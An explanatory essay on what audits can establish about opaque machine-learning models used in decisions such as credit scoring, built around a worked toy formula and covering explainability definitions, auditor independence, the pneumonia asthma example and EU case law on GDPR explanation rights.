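# Explaining complex machine-learning predictions for legal compliance: what audits can establish

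## How complex models make predictions and what an audit of them is

A machine-learning model is a computer program that turns facts about a case into a prediction, using a rule that a learning procedure, not a programmer, derived from records of past cases. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, employers to rank candidates, insurers to set premiums and public bodies to choose which claims to investigate. Many of these models are so complex that the people who built them cannot explain their predictions. Yet the law often requires an organisation making a decision to give reasons, treat people equally and use sound methods. An audit is one way to find out whether the organisation meets these requirements. How much an audit can establish depends on the kind of model, the evidence available to the auditor and the exact question the auditor is trying to answer.

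### From past cases to a decision

A lender might train a model on records of its old loans. Each record lists the borrower's features, such as debt or the number of missed payments, and the outcome, repaid or defaulted. The features are the model's inputs. The developers choose the model's general form but leave its numbers, called parameters, unset. A learning procedure then searches for the parameter values that make the predictions best fit the recorded outcomes.

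A common measure of "best" adds up −ln *p* over all the cases, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the model gave a borrower a 90% chance of repaying, the case adds 0.105 to the total when the borrower repays and 2.303 when the borrower defaults. The procedure adjusts the parameters, usually in small steps, to lower the total. Developers also hold some cases back and test the finished model on them, because a model can match its training records closely and still do badly on new people. In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and colleagues fitted a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote, to 80% of the loans in a small public dataset. It classified 148 of the remaining 200 correctly.

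A model like this outputs a number, the score. To turn scores into decisions, the lender picks a threshold and approves every applicant whose score reaches it. The threshold reflects how much risk the lender wants to take, and the lender can change it without changing the model.

An invented lender keeps the numbers small. Its model has three features, each either 1 or 0: D is 1 for high debt, M is 1 for a recent missed payment and S is 1 for a short credit history. The formula is

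score = 80 − 10D − 10M − 5S − 15DM

where DM means D times M, so that the last term takes 15 points only from applicants who have both high debt and a recent missed payment. The lender approves applicants with 60 or more. Ana has all three features. Her score is 80 − 10 − 10 − 5 − 15 = 40, and the lender refuses her.

Three yes-or-no features allow only eight kinds of applicant:

| High debt | Missed payment | Short history | Score | Decision |
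|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 80 | approve |
| no | no | yes | 75 | approve |
| yes | no | no | 70 | approve |
| no | yes | no | 70 | approve |
| yes | no | yes | 65 | approve |
| no | yes | yes | 65 | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 45 | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | 40 | refuse |

The table shows more clearly than the formula that the lender refuses exactly those applicants who have both high debt and a recent missed payment. At the current threshold, a short credit history never changes a decision, although it always lowers the score by 5 points. If the lender raised the threshold to 70, an applicant with high debt alone would still pass, but one who also had a short credit history would fail.

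This toy model is useful because anyone can read all of it, check statements like these, and compare any explanation or test of the model with how it actually works. Real models of the kind that cause legal difficulty do not allow this comparison.

### Why the developers may not know either

Developers who have a model's code, data and every parameter may still be unable to say why it scores a person as it does. Boosted trees show how this happens. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions in which each path ends in a number. Boosting builds trees one after another, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their numbers to get the score. With 500 trees, each six questions deep, the model contains up to 500 × 64 = 32,000 end values, and any one applicant's score is the sum of 500 of them. The developers can print all 500 and have a complete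 and correct account of the arithmetic, but this hardly gives a reason for the score, because the same feature may appear in hundreds of trees, after different questions each time, raising the score in some and lowering it in others.

Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function to them and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate results need not correspond to anything that has a name, which makes the network harder to explain. *Unlocking the Black Box* (Pavlidis, 2024) lists this among the causes of opacity, along with the number of layers and features, and notes that how a model reaches its answer sometimes baffles its developers.

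In the toy model, a missed payment lowers the score by 10 points for an applicant with low debt and by 25 for one with high debt. Because of this one interaction, no single number describes the effect of a missed payment. A model with 30 features has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples that could interact in this way. If the features are all yes-or-no, there are more than a billion kinds of applicant, too many for anyone to list in a table and search for a pattern.

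Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), separated three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or state agency hides how its system works to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code. The third is scale, which keeps even the developers from understanding the system. A court order or a contract can end secrecy, and a hired specialist can supply expertise, but none of these makes 32,000 numbers intelligible. A bank that buys its credit model from an outside vendor may well face all three kinds of opacity.

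Scale also explains why models that use the same kind of mathematics can differ in how readable they are. *Explaining the Black Box* (De Streel, Bibal and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual division in computer science. Interpretable models, such as linear formulas and decision trees, are simple enough to understand directly, while black-box models need an outside method to explain them, such as approximation by a simpler model. A single small tree is interpretable, but a model that adds together five hundred of them is a black box.

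### Explaining one prediction or the whole model

An explanation can be local, accounting for one prediction, or global, describing the whole model. For Ana, a local explanation might be that she lost 10 points for debt, 10 for the missed payment, 5 for her short history and another 15 for having both the debt and the missed payment. A global explanation of the same lender's model is that it refuses everyone with both high debt and a recent missed payment, and nobody else.

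One can work out a global explanation from local ones, or the reverse, for a readable model but usually not for a complex one, and each kind can mislead a person who wanted the other. An applicant with low debt could correctly infer from Ana's breakdown that a missed payment lowers the score by at least 10 points, but the breakdown doesn't show that the missed payment alone would not lead to a refusal. Global summaries tend to be averages, which may not describe any individual applicant. If one applicant in five has high debt, a missed payment lowers the score by 13 points on average (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 25), but no applicant loses 13 points.

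Damen and colleagues produced both local and global explanations for their random forest. The local explanation covered a single loan that the model rated 82% likely to go bad, and it listed a low checking account balance and the borrower's young age as the main drivers. The global explanation was a plot showing how each feature moved the predictions across the data. Separate software generated both by probing the model after the fact, so whether they accurately describe the model is a separate question.

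De Streel and colleagues quote the European Commission's expert group on AI, which accepted in 2019 that it is "not always possible" to explain why a model produced a particular output. For such cases the group suggested other measures, including auditability. Auditing then partly substitutes for explanation, which works only if an auditor can reach some conclusions without an explanation of the output.

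### The parts of an audit

The international quality standard ISO 9000:2015, reproduced on the *Audit* page of the EU's railway agency (ERA), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) similarly describes an audit as comparing how a product actually behaves with clearly stated expectations, standards and claims. It helps to distinguish four parts of an audit: the claim being examined, the criterion that would settle it, the evidence and the conclusion.

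Two audits of the same claim about the same model can reach opposite conclusions if they use different criteria. Suppose the invented lender claims that it does not hold a short credit history against anyone. If the criterion is that S must not affect the score, the lender fails because the formula contains −5S. If the criterion is only that S must not affect any decision, the lender passes at a threshold of 60, because S changes none of the decisions in the table of eight applicants.

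Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, require audit criteria to be public and specific enough for an auditor to form an unambiguous opinion on each. Their "criterion audit" ends in a determination such as pass or fail, whereas an impact assessment has an open-ended output, such as a ranked list of risks. An audit need not begin with a claim by the organisation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses a system's properties. Its definition of an audit includes evaluation against relevant standards. The paper is about the companies that build the most capable AI systems, but the distinction also applies to a bank.

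The standard used in an audit can be a law. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) lists statutory and regulatory requirements among the possible audit criteria. But statutes are seldom written in terms that can be checked directly against a model. Someone has to turn a requirement such as "equal treatment" into a quantity and a limit, and an auditor who does this makes a legal judgement before looking at any evidence.

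According to Lam and colleagues, an auditor can get evidence by testing the system directly or by letting the organisation run the tests and then examining their quality. Their own procedure uses the second method, partly because auditors who run the tests themselves may be too close to them to judge them well. Lam and colleagues concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping.

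### Who audits, and who pays

Much of what is called an audit lacks some of these parts. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond the model to the system around it. They found large gaps relative to traditional audit expectations, and nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed a new approach instead of applying an existing one. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) argues that without settled standards, outsiders can hardly verify a claim that a system has been audited.

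The auditor's relation to the organisation matters as much as the method. In an internal audit, the organisation's own staff examine the model. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), the purposes of internal audits include checking quality before deployment and assessing compliance with regulations, but outsiders do not regard such audits as credible and independent. In a commissioned audit, the organisation hires and pays an outside firm. In an independent audit, the organisation neither chooses nor pays the auditor; the clearest case is an inspection by a regulator.

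The more common labels are first-, second- and third-party audit, but authors use them inconsistently. ISO defines a second party as someone with an interest in the audited organisation, such as a customer. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts consultancies hired by the developer as second parties and reserves "third-party" for bodies with no contract with the developer. Raji and colleagues observe that others would call the same consultant a third party. So a bank that advertises a third-party audit may have ordered and paid for it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) states that auditees pay for most third-party algorithmic audits.

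Researchers disagree about whether an auditor can be independent if the auditee pays it. Lam and colleagues consider such a fee acceptable if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, as is the norm in financial auditing. They have performed such audits at a firm called BABL AI, so they have a stake in the answer. Ghanem and Al-Bander prefer a four-grade scale of independence. In the lowest grade, an organisation reviews itself. In the second, the reviewer is another of its teams that answers to the same managers, and in the third it is an outside body that the auditee pays. In the highest grade, someone else appoints and pays the auditor, who can enforce a right of access. The scale seems the better guide, because an auditee can influence an auditor in ways other than payment. For example, Raji and colleagues mention that when the consultancy ORCAA audited the hiring-software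 company HireVue, HireVue controlled publication.

Independence does not guarantee a useful audit. Journalists and academics who test systems from outside often have no access to the model or its records. Raji and colleagues note that such testing is not conventionally counted as auditing, although it has exposed flaws. An independent auditor can also ask the wrong question. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the phrase "well-attested irrelevance" for what a high grade for independence provides when the audit is badly designed.

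### What an audit may have to answer

Ana will want to know why the lender refused her, and in many places the law gives her some right to an answer. Her question is about one prediction. An auditor can read the answer directly from the toy model, but a boosted-tree model's prediction is a sum of 500 numbers, and the auditor has to decide which of many possible explanations of that sum should count as the reason.

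A regulator may ask instead whether the lender treats some group unlawfully. Ana's case isn't enough to answer that. Neither is the formula, even though it mentions no group, because the answer also depends on how common high debt and missed payments are among applicants from each group. Young applicants, for example, often have short credit histories, but at a threshold of 60 a short history never changes a decision. If the lender approves young applicants less often, the difference must come from high debt and missed payments.

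Reading the formula cannot show whether the model is sound. It subtracts 15 extra points from people who combine high debt with a missed payment, but finding out whether such people really default more often requires records of loans and their outcomes.

Finally, an auditor may have to establish that the model being audited is the one in use. Lenders refit their models and change their thresholds. A finding in March that a short history never changes a decision would no longer be true in April if the lender had since raised the threshold to 70, even if the formula stayed the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors attach explicit conditions to each finding, so that it lapses automatically when any of them no longer holds.

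## Understanding why a model predicts as it does, and analysing what it does

Ana's question about her refusal and a regulator's question about unlawful treatment require different kinds of knowledge, but people often ask for both when they demand that a model be "explainable". It helps to separate four kinds of claim about a model.

### Four kinds of claim

| Kind of claim | What it concerns | Example from Ana's refusal |
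|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | How the model computes its output | The model starts at 80 and takes off 10, 10, 5 and 15 points |
| Dependence | Which inputs the output would change with | Without the missed payment, Ana would have scored 65 and the lender would have approved her |
| Performance | How well the predictions match what happens, and for whom | Of every 100 past borrowers who scored 40, 30 defaulted |
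| Justification | Whether some rule warrants using the model in this way | The law lets a lender refuse people who have high debt and a recent missed payment |

Dependence needs the most careful definition, and a definition that lets several inputs change together is better than one that changes each input alone. Checking whether any single change would alter the decision gives a sensible result for Ana at the lender's threshold of 60, where her refusal depends on her debt and on her missed payment, but not on her short credit history. At a threshold of 70, the same test implies that her refusal depends on nothing, because she would score 65 without the missed payment, 65 without the debt and 45 without the short history. Removing any two of the three, however, would bring her to 70 or more.

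Someone can know any of the four without the others. An engineer who reads a log of Ana's calculation knows how the model reached her score of 40, but can't tell from the log that she would have scored 15 points higher if she had paid on time. A clerk who can only submit applications and read the results could discover that by resubmitting Ana's with one change. A statistician with only a list of past scores and repayments can work out how often people who scored 40 defaulted. A lawyer may know that the refusal was wrongful without any of this information. For example, if the lender had already signed a contract to lend to Ana, it broke the contract, whatever the model computed.

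Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, give a similar example. A lender uses accurate predictions of default to find people in underserved communities who will tolerate a high interest rate. One can judge this predatory without knowing anything about the model.

But most claims of justification rest on one of the other kinds of claim. For example, if a rule forbids lenders to refuse anyone for a short credit history, Ana's refusal complies only if it does not depend on her short history. Justifying the refusal under that rule therefore requires a claim about what it depends on.

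### Explainability and interpretability

Official documents use the terms "explainability" and "interpretability" but disagree about which is which. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Financial Stability Institute, which works with bank and insurance supervisors. It defines explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, such as why the model recommended accepting an application. It defines interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, and so how the model reached that recommendation.

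NIST, the US standards agency, reverses these definitions in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework it is now revising. There, explainability concerns how a decision was made, and interpretability concerns why it was made and what it means to the user. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the conflict in a footnote. The law firm Debevoise uses definitions closer to NIST's. Its *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) defines explainability as how easily someone can understand the process behind an output, and interpretability as how meaningful and helpful the output is to its intended user. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, treats interpretability as a property of explanations, not of systems.

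A bank that orders an "explainable" model might receive either a list of the main factors behind each score or documentation of the internal computation, and the vendor could defend either one with an official definition. An auditor who sees the word in a contract or policy should find out which of the four kinds of claim it refers to.

The institute's usage is more convenient because it fits computer scientists' habit of calling a short decision tree interpretable. In this usage, a model is interpretable if a person can follow its mechanism, and an output is explainable if someone can account for it, even if only by describing what it depends on. Interpretable models are therefore explainable, but explainable models are not always interpretable. Both properties come in degrees, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to accept the answer "yes, to a certain extent".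 Neither property shows that a model predicts well or that its decisions are justified, so an accurate explanation of Ana's refusal does not show that the refusal was lawful.

Some lawyers think that lawmakers are misled when they accept explainable AI as a substitute for interpretable AI. In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) call explainable AI "fool's gold" for lawmakers who want transparency. They would rather that lawmakers choose between an interpretable model and a black box that may be more accurate, knowing what they give up by choosing either.

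### An argument for auditing without an explanation

If the four kinds of claim are separable, an auditor may be able to do without the mechanism. The argument runs as follows:

1. Most legal criteria concern dependence, performance or justification.
2. An auditor can test these without knowing the mechanism.
3. So an auditor can audit an unexplained model for legal compliance.

"Test" has to mean something looser for justification, since no experiment can show that a rule warrants something. The auditor establishes the facts the rule refers to and then applies the rule. With that looser meaning, the conclusion follows, at least for the criteria that "most" covers, and the dispute is about the premises.

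US credit law illustrates the first premise. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), a lender's stated reasons for a refusal must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored, but need not describe exactly how those factors affected the application. The law firm Debevoise, which distinguishes five kinds of explainability, reaches the same view. It says the credit statute requires "rationale explainability", meaning the main drivers of the decision, but not "model explainability", which would cover every factor, its weight and how the factors combined.

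However, one statute is not enough to support the word "most". *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) examines several areas of European law and concludes that each requires explanations with different properties. For instance, a borrower who is refused a loan wants the reasons for that decision, while product safety law may require an account of the whole model. Anyone who relies on the premise therefore has to check it in each area of law.

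### Whether a rule makes sense

Selbst and Barocas distinguish two ways in which a model can be hard to understand. An inscrutable model, like the boosted trees, is too large for people to follow. A nonintuitive model may have rules that anyone can read, but nobody can explain why they hold. One of their examples is a finding that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. Someone reading a hiring rule that favours such people would understand the rule but not know whether the browser is a sign of initiative, a coincidence or a proxy for membership of some group.

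Regulators and courts have sometimes expected models and tests to make sense as well as be readable. In 2011 the Federal Reserve advised banks to have experts confirm that a model's results "make sense", and a later bulletin recommended that each feature have a "nexus" with creditworthiness. US courts have required an employment test that disproportionately excludes a group to have a "manifest relationship" to job performance. Selbst and Barocas point out that a whole model can have such a relationship even if none of its features does, if it predicts something plainly relevant to the job and is statistically valid. An auditor who reads the requirement this way needs evidence about the model's performance, rather than the reason for each feature that a feature-by-feature reading would require.

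This does not refute the first premise, which covers questions of justification, including whether a rule makes sense. But facts about dependence and performance may not be enough to answer that question. In practice, people who read a model use intuition to judge whether its rules make sense. Selbst and Barocas think that intuition works well for obvious errors but badly for strange patterns, and finding strange patterns is much of the point of machine learning. They want developers to document what they were trying to predict, what constraints they faced and how staff use the scores. A lender that wants to minimise defaults will build a different model from one that wants to maximise profit, and an auditor may be unable to tell from the formula alone which goal the lender had.

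Examining the model's mechanism would therefore not supply the missing evidence, which lies largely outside the model. The two authors add, however, that dealing with inscrutability is a necessary first step, because someone has to be able to see what the relationships are before asking whether they make sense.

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that EU consumer credit law should require "justifiable" AI. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a result, and the context of justification, which is the reasons that support it. Górski thinks that numerical feature weights belong to discovery and give a refused applicant nothing to act on. Under this proposal, the applicant would instead receive the facts of her case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions,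 and an argument that connects them. On this view, a bank cannot justify a refusal merely by pointing to a score, just as a court cannot justify its judgment merely by noting that an expert witness said so.

For Ana, the justification might be that the lender's published terms exclude borrowers with a high risk of default, that she has high debt and a recent missed payment, and that people with both default more often. None of this describes the computation, which supports the first premise. But the justification would be worthless if the model had refused her because of something else, such as her postcode. Górski suggests that language models could in principle write these justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules, but concedes that such models are prone to present false information as fact. An auditor should distrust a persuasive justification until tests confirm that the decision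 depends on the facts in it. Asking lenders for justifications therefore makes accurate claims about what the decision depends on more important, even if applicants never see the model's weights.

### The comparison with human deciders

Another argument for the first premise is that the law does not require people to explain the mechanism behind their decisions. Debevoise describes a loan officer who turns down a mortgage. She may not know how far her view of the economy influenced her, or exactly why she doubted that the applicant's side income would last. Lawyers who agree to hire a student may each give a different explanation. They can still give their main reasons, the information they considered and the procedure they followed, and Debevoise argues that companies can do the same for most decisions made with generative AI. Górski makes a similar point about judges, who are not expected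 to report which of their neurons fired. Some philosophers conclude that demanding more of machines is a double standard.

The comparison with human decision-makers seems right about mechanism but less convincing about reasons. An applicant can question a loan officer, who has to stand by what she said, and an appeal court can overturn a judgment because its stated reasons are bad in law, whatever actually motivated the judge. A credit model gives no reasons that anyone could question in this way. A language model will produce reasons if asked, but they are no substitute, because Debevoise warns that its account of its own answer "almost certainly won't be accurate". Somebody at the lender therefore has to adopt a reason and answer for it, and needs evidence that the reason is true of the model. People's accounts of their own motives are often inaccurate too, but that could equally be a reason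 to distrust both kinds of account.

A model's errors can also affect more people than an eccentric loan officer's, because a lender may use the same model for every applicant. But this uniformity makes the model easier to examine. An auditor can resubmit Ana's application a thousand times, changing only one fact each time, whereas a loan officer would remember the earlier versions. An unexplained model may well be less opaque than a person about what its decisions depend on and how well it performs.

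### What tests leave open

One objection to the second premise is that tests show only how a model behaves in the cases the auditor tries. How much this matters depends on the kind of claim being tested. One test is enough to show that Ana's refusal depends on her missed payment. But to show by testing that a short credit history never changes a decision, the auditor would have to try every possible applicant.

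The toy model has only eight possible inputs, but a model with 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion. Suppose that, because of a fault, such a model refuses everyone who has one particular combination of values for 25 of the features. Only 32 of the possible inputs fit that combination, and an auditor who tried a million inputs at random would have about a 97% chance of missing all of them. The fault may be harmless if no real applicant has that combination. But real applicants are not spread evenly over the possible inputs, so the combination could be common among them.

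An accuracy estimate based on cases held back from training holds only for people and conditions like those in the records. Selbst and Barocas say there are "countless reasons" why such a test can fail to predict how a model will perform in the real world, although practitioners still regard it as the main way to justify using one.

If a model's mechanism is simple enough to reason about, knowing it helps with the claims that tests leave open. Anyone can work out from the lender's formula that applicants with both high debt and a missed payment never score more than 45, and that all others score at least 65. At a threshold of 60, the 5 points for a short history therefore cannot change the decision. Nobody can work out such things by reading the 32,000 end values of a boosted-tree model.

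An auditor who does not know how a model computes its predictions can therefore still show that a particular prediction depends on a particular input, and can measure how well the model performs on average. The auditor can also refute a universal claim about the model by finding one exception. Confirming a universal claim requires either testing every input or arguing from how the model computes its predictions.

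### Two models with identical outputs

Suppose the lender also has a model made of 500 trees whose outputs sum to the eight scores in the table. The formula and the trees then give every possible applicant the same score, so their predictions depend on the inputs in the same way and perform equally well. If a legal criterion concerns only dependence and performance, both models comply or neither does. A regulator who accepts the formula but rejects the trees must be relying on some further requirement.

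Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite such a requirement in standards from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, under which a firm must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model. A law might also forbid a lender to use a certain fact at all. For example, a version of the formula could take 5 points from women and give them back in a later line. Its scores would match the original's for everyone, so comparing outputs would not reveal the difference, and someone would have to read the program to find it. The lender would still have used its applicants' sex, and a strict ban might apply.

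The formula and the trees also differ in how much an auditor can learn about them. For criteria about behaviour, readability affects whether anyone can know that a model is lawful, but not whether it is lawful. With only eight possible applicants, the auditor can tabulate both models' predictions, so the difference disappears. With 30 features, someone reading a short formula could confirm claims about every possible applicant that someone testing the trees could not, even though the same claims are true of both. If someone proved that the two models always agree, the auditor could study the formula and apply every finding about behaviour to the trees. But testing will not establish that they always agree, because that is also a claim about every possible applicant.

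### Drugs that work by unknown mechanisms

Medicine offers a precedent for relying on things that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century although researchers are still uncertain why it works. They rely on evidence that patients who take these drugs do better. Theory has sometimes misled doctors. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast and the muscle beneath it because they believed that taking more tissue would prevent the cancer's return. Trials eventually showed that patients lived just as long after smaller operations.

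Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, names the two sides of the debate over when clinicians may use the output of a black-box AI system. On the Validation View, they may use it if the system has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, they must also have an explanation of why the system produced the output.

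Holm defends the Explanation View, but mainly for decisions that doctor and patient should make together. In one example, a system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor knows that the system is accurate but can't tell her why this treatment is likely to work better than the alternatives, which she needs to know to make a choice. Holm allows that validated accuracy may sometimes be enough for decisions that doctor and patient don't need to share.

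Where the law entitles Ana to reasons, her lender is in the doctor's position. A study showing that the model predicts defaults well would help the lender defend using it, but would not give her those reasons. Fresz and colleagues report a similar dispute in company law. Many scholars see no problem in directors relying on a black box if its results are correct and the company monitors it properly. Others believe that a director who does so makes an unfounded decision and breaches the duty of care.

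The analogy with drugs is weak in another respect. In a trial, researchers assign the treatment at random, so they measure the drug's effect on patients. A lender usually validates a credit model by comparing the model's predictions with the outcomes of past loans. This can show that the model predicts well under the conditions in which the lender made those loans, but acting on the predictions may change those conditions.

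### The pneumonia model

A medical project from the mid-1990s shows how dangerous such a change could be. Researchers compared several machine-learning methods for estimating a pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But Caruana (2017) recounts that another method, which produces readable rules, had learned from the data that patients with asthma were at lower risk.

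The pattern was real. Asthmatics often sought care sooner, and hospitals considered them at very high risk, so they treated them aggressively and often put them in intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that sent them home because of a low risk score would have withheld the treatment that made the score low. The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients and instead chose logistic regression, a simpler method based on a weighted sum.

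Whether the asthma rule was an error depends on its use. A low score for asthmatics was correct for finding the patients most likely to die under the care that hospitals already gave, but dangerous for deciding who could safely do without that care. Accuracy on past records could not reveal the danger, because the rule fitted those records. Reading the rule alone could not reveal it either, because readers also had to know how hospitals treat asthmatics.

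The problem was one reason Caruana, Lou and colleagues developed models that are both accurate and readable in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They used generalised additive models, which add up a separate contribution for each feature, so an expert can inspect the features one by one. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that such a model also associated a history of chest pain or heart disease with lower risk. The researchers believe the neural network of the 1990s had learned this too, but they had not known because the rule-based method had produced no such rules.

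This is the strongest evidence against the second premise, because the researchers knew of one bad pattern and had no reason to look for the others. It is not decisive, because an auditor with black-box access could have switched each feature on and off in turn for many patients and would probably have found all three. The auditor would still have had to recognise the patterns as dangerous, which was fairly easy for asthma but might not be for something less familiar. Selbst and Barocas ask what an expert should make of a model that links survival to skin cancer. The expert would be wrong to simply dismiss the link, but has no ready explanation for it.

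A lender could make the same mistake as the hospital. Suppose its staff used to make monthly calls to borrowers who had missed a payment, and these borrowers then repaid more reliably than others. A model trained on the records would raise the score of anyone with a missed payment, and its predictions would be accurate until the lender stopped the calls. An auditor could discover by testing the model that a missed payment raises the score, but would have to ask the staff about the calls to find out why.

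## What the law requires a decision-maker to explain

What Ana's lender must tell her depends on where she applies and how much of the decision it left to the model. In the EU, she could rely on data protection law and perhaps the AI Act. In the United States, a credit statute from the 1970s entitles her to the main reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a program made the decision.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

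The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine alone has made, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A controller that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

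Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require controllers to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions without being asked, and Article 15(1)(h) lets a person request it. The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of an individual decision only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create rights, so lawyers argued for years about whether this right existed.

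Another dispute was about who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation from either company, because the agency would deny having made the decision and the lender would not usually know how the agency had calculated the score.

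An auditor can investigate whether loan officers make the decisions themselves. If they follow the score in 998 cases out of 1,000, the lender will struggle to show that they do. The Court set no percentage, however, and an officer who agrees with the score may still have considered the case properly. The auditor therefore needs to know how often officers disagree with the score, what they look at, and how long they spend on each case.

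### A phone contract worth €10 a month

The leading case on Article 15(1)(h) is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), also from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, called CK in the judgment. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet that rated her as not creditworthy enough.

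Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that because of its trade secrets it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The decision became final, but the agency told her nothing more. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, the city refused because it thought the agency had already complied.

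A statement about weights did not help Ana because it did not explain her own result. Suppose her lender used a simpler formula that started at 80 and took off 10 points each for high debt, a missed payment and a short credit history. The lender could truthfully tell her that it gave the three features equal weight, but she would not learn whether her own data had lowered her score, or whether she had missed the threshold by 1 point or by 30.

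CK challenged the city's refusal in Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what the agency owed her. The court appointed an expert, who drew up a list of minimum disclosures:

- the personal data about CK that the agency had used to form its factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency had assigned to CK for each factor
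- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value

If the agency treated everyone between 25 and 34 alike, for example, CK would need to know those limits to check the value it gave her for age. The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's. CK could then have checked whether the agency had described its method accurately.

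The information the agency gave CK, including her score, showed that she had very good credit standing. Yet the assessment it had given the operator implied that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. Either the agency had given her a different result from the one the operator used, or its account of how it reached that result left out something important. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the law entitled her to enough information to find out which.

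### The procedure and principles actually applied

The Court held in February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making works and of its result. For automated decisions, the main purpose of this right is to help people contest them, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons. The controller must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

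A controller cannot meet its duty to explain by sending someone a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, since neither is concise and intelligible enough. The model's complexity does not excuse the controller from explaining. The Court did not adopt the expert's list. CK is not necessarily entitled to the formula, and an agency that sent her only the formula would not have complied.

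For profiling like CK's, the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested, as an alternative, that the Vienna court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Ana's lender could tell her that without the missed payment, she would have scored 65 and been approved. The lender can establish this by experiment because it is a claim about how the result depends on her data.

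Stopping there would be risky for the lender. The Court said only that a national court "could" accept such a statement, and its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is equally tentative. The judgment also requires that people be able to understand which of their personal data the controller used. The model took 5 points off Ana's score for her short credit history, but at a threshold of 60 this made no difference to her refusal. The lender could therefore describe everything the refusal depended on without mentioning her credit history. A lender that wants to be safe should list the data it used as well as the changes that would have altered the decision.

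The words "actually applied" are the most important for an audit, because they require the explanation to be true of the model. A clear explanation of a different procedure is not enough. The Court applied this requirement to the contradiction in CK's case. If the Vienna court confirmed that the agency had given the operator a different result, the agency would have to explain how it reached that result. If the agency had only failed to give CK the profile it prepared for the operator, she could obtain it under her ordinary right of access to her data.

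But the Court did not say that a person must receive enough information to test the explanation for herself. It observed that she can use another part of Article 15 to check whether her personal data are correct. Yet an agency could hold accurate data about CK and still give her a false account of how it used them.

### Trade secrets

A regulator or court is better placed to discover a false explanation than the person who receives it. If a controller believes that the information a person has asked for contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow a country to decide the outcome in advance like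 this.

The GDPR separately empowers data protection authorities to obtain all the information they need for their work. With the formula and a year of scores, an authority could therefore do the check the Vienna expert had proposed, recalculating the scores and looking for any that did not match. Even if CK received only a short description of the method, she would have better reason to believe it.

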